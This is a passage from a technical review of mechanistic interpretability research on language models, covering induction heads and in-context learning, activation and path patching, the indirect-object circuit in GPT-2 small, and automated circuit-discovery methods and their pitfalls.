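Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They subtract the two in both orders, but here the score is the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, so a higher score means the extra context helps more. In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats until roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training. By about 5 billion it had reached 0.4, and it stayed there. Nats are the units of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, so a difference of 0.4 nats is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the right token by about 1.5.

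Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models also got better at completing "Dursley" where the name recurs. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which follows two instances of "Mrs Dursley", as one would expect from a mechanism that copies whatever followed the same word last time.

This capability is emergent in the training sense, and the objection about metrics is weak here because the score is a difference between two losses. It is hardly emergent across model sizes. One-layer models never acquire much of it, but a two-layer model ends up with about the same score as one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict every token better, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, before the tokens that the score compares.

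Two things can appear together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues suggest a possible common cause, which is that the models may learn at this point a general ability to combine heads across layers, enabling induction heads and other mechanisms at once. The timing evidence is also coarse for the large models, which had only about 15 saved checkpoints each.

### Moving the transition

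They therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In the "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at position j with the key at the position before:

new kⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁.

The head learns α during training, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. In the example, the key for C at position 3 now contains some of the key for B, so a query for B can match it directly, without a previous-token head. If induction heads drive the transition, one-layer models should now go through it, and deeper models should do so sooner. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should still occur at the original time.

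With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than they did without them. The one-layer result counts against the common cause, at least in models this small, because a single layer has no other layers to combine with. Smeared keys could help any computation that uses neighbouring tokens, though, and the team presented the experiment only for one- and two-layer models.

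Ablation gave further evidence. When the team removed induction heads from small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They found the same result in small models with MLPs but regarded it as only suggestive, and they had no ablations for the full-scale models.

Researchers can test a claim about why the ability appeared when it did by intervening while it forms, whereas ablating a finished model measures, at best, what the model relies on at the end of training.

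Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, show that ablating one head at a time can be misleading. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on short sequences containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then a third image to label, from the same class as one of the first two. Accuracy stuck at 50%, the result of guessing between the two labels in the sequence, and then jumped to 99.99%. Several induction heads had formed. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect, so a researcher relying on single ablations might have dismissed them all. But when the team removed every second-layer head except the strongest, accuracy was still 98%, and some of the weaker heads also did well alone. The heads' contributions add up,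 and the remaining heads can compensate for a missing one.

The spare heads did help during training. Networks limited to one second-layer head from the start also learned the task, but they went through the transition later.

### A sharp change from smooth parts

To find out why the change is so abrupt, Singh and colleagues used a technique they call clamping. They forced part of the computation to give its correct result from the first step of training and watched how the network learned the rest.

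A small calculation shows what to expect. Suppose success depends on the product of three quantities a, b and c, and training reduces the error ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at a rate proportional to

bc(1 − abc).

If all three start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. As they slowly increase, each speeds up the others, and the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau. Clamping b and c at 1 raises the initial rate for a to 0.9, ninety times higher, and a then approaches its target along a smooth exponential curve. The output needs all three parts, and each part is also slow to learn until the others work.

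The induction circuit behaved in much the same way. Clamping only the previous-token head's attention left the transition almost unchanged. Clamping everything the first layer contributes shortened it from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. With the whole matching operation clamped, the network learned to copy the label along a smooth curve. From these and similar runs the team identified three interacting parts:

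- the first layer marks each position with the previous token;
- the induction head matches its query to the right mark;
- the induction head copies the label to the output.

Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy, but copying can also delay the transition when the data changes. Increasing the number of image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and increasing the number of possible labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the transition, so the team could not have identified the cause from its timing alone.

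This explains the sudden change in behaviour much more completely than Olsson and colleagues could, but the evidence comes from one synthetic task and a network with no MLP blocks. No one has run a comparable clamping experiment on the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Function-vector heads

In-context learning also commonly means few-shot learning, where the prompt contains worked examples and the model has to complete a new one. For example, the prompt might list ten words, each followed by its opposite, and then a new word whose opposite the model has to give. Olsson and colleagues chose the loss-based score because it is more general, and assumed that it correlates on average with performance on few-shot tasks.

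In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the two measures depend on different heads. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

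Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score barely overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in seven models they did not overlap at all. But the scores are correlated: function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. Ablating the top induction heads therefore removes some function-vector heads too. When those were spared, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters harmed few-shot accuracy no more than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. On the loss-based score, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size.

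Ablation results without this control are harder to interpret. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, and a model with 3 billion to somewhat above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. This comparison does not rule out that the overlap Yin and Steinhardt found contributed to the drop, but the task is closer to literal pattern completion, where induction heads should matter most.

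Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through eight training checkpoints of seven models from the public Pythia series. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. One explanation is that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism, which is more effective and replaces it. Another is that these heads perform both functions and only appear to lose induction as their attention spreads. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first, because heads with little induction behaviour still matter a great deal for few-shot accuracy, but they acknowledge that it does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction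 scores.

Average few-shot accuracy starts to rise when induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads do, and then climbs gradually with no sign of a single jump. The cause of the early gains remains unclear because the ablations were done only on fully trained models. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop, which would be the counterpart of the smeared-key experiment.

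### Competition between solutions

A network can often solve the same training examples either by using the context or by memorising them in its weights, and the training data affect which method it uses. Chan and colleagues reported in 2022 that in-context learning is more likely when items in the data occur in bursts and many classes are rare. Singh and colleagues took up their project partly because an earlier study by some of them had found that in-context learning can disappear if training continues for long enough. An ablation of the final network would not detect an ability that had already disappeared.

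Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give a mathematical account of this competition. They define a class of tasks in which a model must predict a token from a list of short blocks, some of which are relevant. The class includes completing A B C A B, as well as versions with longer matches or several look-ups in a row. For attention-only transformers trained on these tasks, they prove that the space of weights contains a low-dimensional surface that gradient descent never leaves if it starts there. Each point on the surface is described by a few numbers, which give the strength of each elementary operation in each component, such as comparing two tokens or stepping back one position.

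Researchers can then study a few coordinates instead of millions of weights, without freezing some parts of the network while others learn. Musat and colleagues use the surface to derive how data statistics determine whether the network relies on memory or context. They also report that when several in-context circuits could solve a task, the random starting weights determine which one forms, with sharp boundaries between the regions that favour each. This would explain why two training runs on the same data can end with different circuits. They have only experimental evidence, not a proof, that training from an ordinary starting point moves towards the surface. They say the theory extends to models with MLP blocks, but their main analysis leaves those out.

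### The local learning coefficient

Unlike prefix-matching scores and clamping, the local learning coefficient does not require a researcher to know what to look for. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour, and Barez and colleagues include it among the mathematical foundations of the field.

The coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of weight settings around a local minimum whose loss is within ε of that minimum shrinks as ε does. The volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε. With one weight and a loss of w², the acceptable range is 2ε^(1/2) wide, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the minimum is flatter and the range is 2ε^(1/4) wide, so λ is 1/4. A quadratic bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. A lower λ means that the network can vary its weights more without raising the loss much,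 so it is effectively a simpler model.

Nobody can compute such a volume directly for a transformer. Researchers estimate λ by taking many small, noisy gradient steps around w*, with a pull that keeps them close, and recording the loss as they go:

λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss on the way − loss at w*),

where n is the number of training examples. If small disturbances raise the loss a lot, the estimate is high.

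In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues estimated this coefficient at checkpoints of a small transformer trained on text, with two layers and no MLP blocks. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate stopped rising or falling. These stages matched changes identified by other means: the model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and then formed previous-token heads and finally induction heads. The coefficient thus showed when a known circuit formed, without any description of it. It could not identify what had formed, so they used head-by-head scores for that. The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings, and the theory assumes a local minimum, which a network still in training has generally not reached.

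### Early warning from internals

A measure of a model's internals would give early warning of a capability if it changed before behaviour did and researchers could compute it from the checkpoints they already had. Few results meet both conditions. The progress measures for modular addition change well before test accuracy does, but computing them requires knowing which frequencies the fully trained network uses. Researchers can compute the prefix-matching score from any checkpoint, but it rises in the same window as in-context learning, so it gives no early warning.

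Learned features have a similar problem. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to map when interpretable features appear across checkpoints, layers and model sizes. Such a map needs features that stay comparable over training, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows how easily this comparability is lost. It studies the matrix that turns final activations into logits in Pythia-160M. A sparse autoencoder trained on the last checkpoint fitted that checkpoint well but failed on early ones. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint fitted better, but they used many more features at once and gave no way to match features between checkpoints. One dictionary trained on all the checkpoints solved both problems, but it can't be used for forecasting because it requires the later checkpoints.

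In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested saved checkpoints of nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. The models reached a fixed accuracy threshold on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic came late. Models mostly learned tasks that chain two operations, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals, after they learned the separate operations. This is partly a result of exact-match scoring, which counts a chained task as correct only if every step is correct. The consistent order disappeared when the team defined emergence relative to each model's best score instead of a fixed threshold.

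They then predicted the whole learning curve of a held-out chained task from tasks with similar function vectors, and explained 68% to 84% of the variance on average, depending on the model. But each prediction used the other tasks' scores at the same training step, so the method can estimate the result of a test that wasn't run but cannot yet forecast the model's performance later in training.

Singh and colleagues raise the more promising possibility of using short training runs on parts of the induction circuit to predict how a change in the data would shift the transition. The runs could be short because each clamped part learns much faster than the full circuit. The prediction would be based on a mechanism, but the method only works if someone has already found that mechanism in another network.

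### Forecasts from fine-tuning

The most direct attempt to forecast emergence across model sizes does not examine internals at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, start from the observation that a model which fails a task when prompted may manage it after fine-tuning, that is, further training on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models leave chance performance at a weaker stage of general training, and more examples move that point further back. The method runs the relationship in reverse:

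1. Take checkpoints that still perform at chance with a few-shot prompt.
2. Fine-tune copies of them on different amounts of task data, D.
3. Model accuracy as A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, where L is the checkpoint's loss in general training and E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears.
4. Fit E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, and read off its value when D is only the number of examples in the prompt.

They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true value, which was their criterion for success. They then withheld the stronger checkpoints to see how early the method still worked.

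| Benchmark | Task | Compute at emergence, relative to the strongest model used |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

These tests are fair in that the fit never used the larger models' results, but the events they forecast had already happened, and Snell and colleagues compared alternative formulas for E(D) on the same four benchmarks. They made only one forecast of an unobserved event, for APPS, a set of programming problems on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but the series had no model of that size to test the prediction.

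Snell and colleagues also scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability of the right answer, a continuous measure, and still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise. Switching to a continuous measure therefore does not remove every case of emergence across scale.

A fourfold lead in compute is useful but short. Snell and colleagues contrast it with the thousandfold extrapolations that OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to improve. They do not know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a transition that further general training would have caused anyway, or it might expose a mechanism that the weaker model already had but did not use. Accuracy looks the same in both cases, but if the mechanism was already there, the components responsible for it should be present in the checkpoint before fine-tuning.

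## Indirect objects and copied sequences: searching for circuits by intervention

Singh and colleagues could clamp parts of the induction circuit because they already knew what the parts were. More often, researchers have only a trained model and a behaviour to explain, and must first find the components responsible. They search by changing activations inside the model and seeing how the output changes.

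A standard test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) maps a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The study covers a single fully trained model, so it provides no evidence that the ability is emergent in either sense.

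### Activation patching

Activation patching takes three runs of the model:

1. a clean run on the original sentence;
2. a corrupted run on a similar sentence that lacks the information the task needs, such as one with three unrelated names;
3. a patched run, which repeats one of these with an activation copied in from the other.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Researchers often rescale it so that 0 means corrupted behaviour and 1 means clean behaviour:

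recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, and copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises it to 1.5. The recovery is (1.5 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 0.4, so this head restores 40% of the behaviour. This is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient. Noising copies the corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. If noising lowers the logit difference to 2.9, the recovery is 0.8, so the model has lost only 20% of the behaviour.

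Both tests can mislead when components work together. An idealised pair of heads makes this clear:

| How the two heads combine | Recovery after denoising one | Recovery after noising one |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 |

Testing one head at a time could make important heads look irrelevant. Noising one head changes nothing if the other is enough on its own, as with the spare induction heads in the last section, and denoising one head restores nothing if the model needs both.

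### The indirect-object circuit

Patching a head measures everything it affects, including effects that pass through later heads. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads communicate directly, so they developed path patching. To measure the direct effect of a sender head on some chosen receivers, they did the following:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
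2. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name version.
3. Record what the receivers would now compute, for example the queries of certain later heads.
4. Run the original sentence once more with those recorded values inserted at the receivers, and let everything after them recompute.

Because the other heads are frozen in step 2, the change can reach the receivers only directly or through MLP blocks. Each combination of sender and receivers takes two more runs, and someone has to choose the receivers. The team worked backwards from the final logits, finding the heads that write to them, then the heads that influence those, and so on, and ended with 26 heads.

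| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", record that the previous token was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on where the first "John" was |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", collect this information and steer the name movers away from "John" |
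| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if someone removes the name movers |

Together they carry out a simple algorithm that finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The induction heads in the last section copied a token to the output, but in this circuit later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to a position. A head that passes the standard induction test may therefore play a different role in another circuit.

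The team also patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and found that these heads transmit two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first appeared. The logit difference was roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, random or reversed. Reversing only the position signal should therefore give −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, which means the model gave "John" the higher logit.

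If the model relies on detecting the duplicated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is a real prediction from the circuit, although the team admits that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

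The account explains little of what the MLP blocks do. Removing any single one after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model prefer the wrong name on average.

### Automated searches

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components, and deletes edges one at a time:

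1. Choose a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ.
2. Starting at the output, take an edge and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Compare the resulting predictions with the full model's, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
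5. Repeat for every edge, working back towards the input.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The compute required grows with the number of edges because each needs its own test. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models with up to 80,581 edges. ACDC is also greedy, so it never restores an edge it has deleted. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one. Whichever edge ACDC tests first looks unimportant, so ACDC deletes it, and the other then becomes essential. The order of testing, or a tiny difference in the measurements, determines which edge appears in the circuit.

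Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing edges separately by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. For an edge from component u to component v,

effect ≈ (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v).

Two forward runs and one backward run per pair of prompts give a score for every edge, and researchers keep the edges with the highest scores. The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the clean and corrupted values, and it can be badly wrong when the metric doesn't. For example, a metric might equal an activation a until a reaches 1 and stay at 1 from then on. If a is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the gradient at a = 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

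The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In this example the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the estimate is 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1, which is correct. Each point requires another forward and backward run, but the number of runs still does not depend on the number of edges.

EAP-IG is fast, but it scores edges independently, so the highest-scoring ones may not connect into a working circuit. In the four larger models that Makou and colleagues tested on a copying task, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. The ranking of the two methods may depend on the task, since a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a shared benchmark.

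### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to suffer badly. Other heads that had contributed little before took over the name movers' role, and the team named eight of them backup name movers. They suspect, but did not test, that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of compensation in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect.

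The effect of removing a name mover therefore understates how much the intact model relies on it. Removing the name movers can also overstate the role of the backup heads, which matter a great deal once the name movers are gone but may do little in normal use.

Self-repair also weakens faithfulness as a test. With everything outside the 26 heads replaced by average activations, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, so the faithfulness score gives no reason to include those heads. Wang and colleagues added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether performance changes by the same amount. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for sets that would expose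 a difference, they found some for which the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, so the circuit is incomplete by their own test.

### Results that depend on the ablation

A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the rest of the network. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests the 26-head circuit with three kinds of replacement. Mean ablation uses average activations, resample ablation uses activations from a sentence with three unrelated names, and optimal ablation uses constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's. The paper calculates faithfulness with the recovery formula, substituting the circuit for the patched run and a fully ablated model for the corrupted run.

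| Replacement | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | 100% | 10.0% |

The circuit looks almost perfect under mean ablation but mediocre under resample ablation. Circuits found by Edge Pruning, an automated method, scored above 1 under mean ablation (1.486), meaning they separated the two names more strongly than the model does.

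No replacement is best for every purpose. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC found them perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted prompts. But in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant.

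The last column of the table shows a more worrying problem than the variation in faithfulness. When the model picks the wrong name, the circuit usually picks the right one. This barely affects average scores because GPT-2 small made only 225 errors on a test set of 26,000 sentences. Every manual or automated circuit for the task had the same problem. Under mean ablation, each matched at least 97% of the model's right answers and at most 42% of its errors.

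When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins, all the indirect-object circuits still reproduced the right ones better. So the gap isn't just a result of the model's errors being mostly near-ties, which any small disturbance could flip. They then searched for heads that would make the circuit reproduce the errors. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the manual circuit raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, with a loss of only 0.41 percentage points on right answers. The model's mistakes therefore come largely from computation that the published circuit leaves out.

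### Different circuits for different prompts

The 26-head circuit is an average over 15 sentence templates, each with the names in both orders. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, works backwards from a head's attention to a particular token, using only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt.

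Before normalisation, the attention from position d to position s is xᵈ · Ωxˢ, where xᵈ and xˢ are the residual streams at the two positions and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. A standard matrix decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ with strengths σₖ:

attention score = Σ σₖ(xᵈ · uₖ)(vₖ · xˢ).

Since xᵈ is a sum of what earlier components wrote, each combination of a component and a direction makes a separate contribution. ACC++ ranks these contributions and removes the largest first, until the head would no longer attend to that token. The removed contributions, called signals, caused the head to attend there. The method does the same for xˢ, then repeats the procedure for the components that wrote the signals.

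The resulting circuits fell into clusters. In GPT-2 small, they depended on the order of the names, so "Mary and John went" and "John and Mary went" led to different circuits. In Pythia-160M, they depended on smaller changes in wording. Circuits in different clusters shared many heads, but those heads received different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as distinct mechanisms for finding the indirect object. When they translated the task into other languages, the model again reused components, but the signals were often specific to one language.

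If this is right, "name mover" describes a head's job but not how the head selects which name to move. The evidence has two weaknesses. ACC++ explains where heads attend but not what the MLP blocks do with the information. Makou and colleagues also point out that the team did not check whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from another, so the circuits may look different for reasons unrelated to the model's computation.

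### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues ran that check on a copying task. Each prompt contains five tokens, a target token, ten distracting tokens, and then the first five tokens again. The model has to produce the target. In the corrupted version, random tokens replace the repeated five. The team kept the rule the same and varied how common the tokens were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control that sampled tokens in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models under these five conditions, with three independent samples of tokens per condition, for a total of 75 runs.

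The models had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The smallest got 30% to 67% of the prompts right, depending on the band, and every larger model got at least 92.9%. Accuracy improved greatly between 70 and 160 million parameters, but the smallest model already performed far above chance, so copying does not count as emergent across these sizes.

Circuits from the same band shared slightly more of their combined edges than circuits from different bands. The difference was 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points and was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens were also bigger. The share of a circuit's edges that appeared in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest. A researcher who compared only the circuit diagrams could conclude that larger models develop separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

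The team tested this by taking the edges common to all five conditions and adding the edges that they classed as specific to one band. If those edges really served that band, they should help it much more than the others. The team calculated

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other bands) / (gain on the band the edges came from).

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest figure was 81%, in the smallest model. (In every model the gain equals the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit. The added set may therefore have been everything outside the core, and not only the edges unique to one band, as the paper defines it. Either way, what ACDC found with one band's tokens works almost as well on the others.)

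A looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict core, limited to edges found in all five, did much worse and kept 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Even so, it contained all 25 of that model's heads with the classic induction pattern and a disproportionate number of its previous-token heads. The circuits seem to share the mechanism from the last section and differ in the other edges that ACDC happened to keep.

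Repeating the search within one band gave the same result. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, but a circuit from one run performed as well on another run's prompts as on its own. The team calls this phantom specialization, meaning circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in function. ACDC's greedy deletions are a likely cause, since a slight change in the prompts can affect which of several equivalent routes remains.

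Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. Circuits still did 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on their own band. This advantage disappeared when the team replaced missing activations with zeros, but zeros also left the three largest models near chance, where an advantage would be hard to detect. The team also swapped residual streams between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, as it did for swaps within a band. Those swaps worked best in late layers, where the answer may already be in place, so they show mainly that the model stores its answer in the same form for rare and common words.

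The full models reached their final answer later for rare tokens, typically 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. This was the one effect of frequency that was not a by-product of the search, and its cause is unknown.

#### How scores get inflated

Researchers can score a circuit with an edge-level test, which keeps only the edges that the search selected, or a source-level test, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the search selects one, the source-level test keeps all 200.

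In the largest model, the strict core was about 12% accurate in the edge-level test and about 97% accurate in the source-level test, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the inflation was 22 points. The 85-point figure is for a deliberately incomplete circuit, so published scores are not necessarily inflated by that much. But Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies use source-level tests or something similar, which can hide that a circuit is missing most of what it needs.

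Comparing models of different sizes can also mislead. The share of universal edges and the relative size of the circuit had a correlation of 0.96 across all the circuits, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. Someone looking for signs of emergence across scale could easily mistake the overall correlation for a law.

#### Would the tests detect real specialization?

A test that finds no specialization is informative only if it can detect specialization where it exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt indicated which rule applied. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that recall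 from the table depended on MLP blocks.

| | Circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (shared edges / combined edges) | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Transfer | 0.999 (accuracy ratio) | −0.056 (transfer efficiency) |

The method detected the difference in all six models, so it can recognise separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. It might still miss subtler differences, such as those between two mechanisms in a large pretrained model that share many heads.

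The team repeated the main analyses on a grammatical task in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a noun. Transfer efficiency was again high, at 94% to 99%, but circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. In one of the five models, circuits kept a small but statistically significant advantage on the band they came from.

These results come from two narrow tasks, one family of models and one kind of variation in the input. The circuits also treat each edge as a single unit at all token positions, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without the transfer test detecting it. The team also did not look at features inside components, where Franco and colleagues found their differences. The two studies are therefore compatible. Changing token frequency seems to change the circuit but not the mechanism, while changing the order of the names may change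 the mechanism even though many of the same heads remain in use.

### Several algorithms in one small network

Finding several incompatible mechanisms that fit the same evidence is a deeper problem than finding many circuits for one mechanism, which is mostly a nuisance. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the deeper problem in a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

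They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and 25 ways of assigning logic gates to neurons that matched the activations exactly.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two algorithms, one that combines "A or B" with "not both" and one that combines "B but not A" with "A but not B".

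| A | B | A or B | Not both | B but not A | A but not B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms reach the same final answers through different intermediate steps. To test an algorithm, the team used interchange interventions, which copy an activation from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements among the neurons. By the field's criteria, then, the network runs both algorithms in many places, and there is no way to choose between them using those criteria.

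XOR has only four input combinations, so it's unusually easy to explain in several ways. A richer task would rule out some of the alternatives. But larger networks have many more places to look for an algorithm, and Makou and colleagues note that the number of valid explanations in this study grew dramatically with network size. Nobody can search GPT-2 small exhaustively, so we don't know how many alternatives there are to the 26-head account.

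Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. Researchers could accept that explanations are not unique and require only that they predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. Or they could set stricter criteria that fewer explanations would meet. The looser standard may be enough for an engineer who wants to fix a particular error. It is less satisfactory for explaining an emergent capability, because the reason a mechanism formed in training depends on which mechanism it was.

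The evidence does not support speaking of "the" circuit for a task. Wang's team found a circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, given their templates, their three-name sentences and mean ablation. Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times, keeping the edges found in most runs and scoring them at edge level, and testing a circuit under other conditions before claiming that it is specialised. These steps would make the circuit more reliable, but they would not show which algorithm it runs. That requires an experiment in which the rival algorithms would produce different results, as when testing for dependence on a − b distinguished the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm.

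## Two-step factual recall: learned features or neurons as the units of explanation

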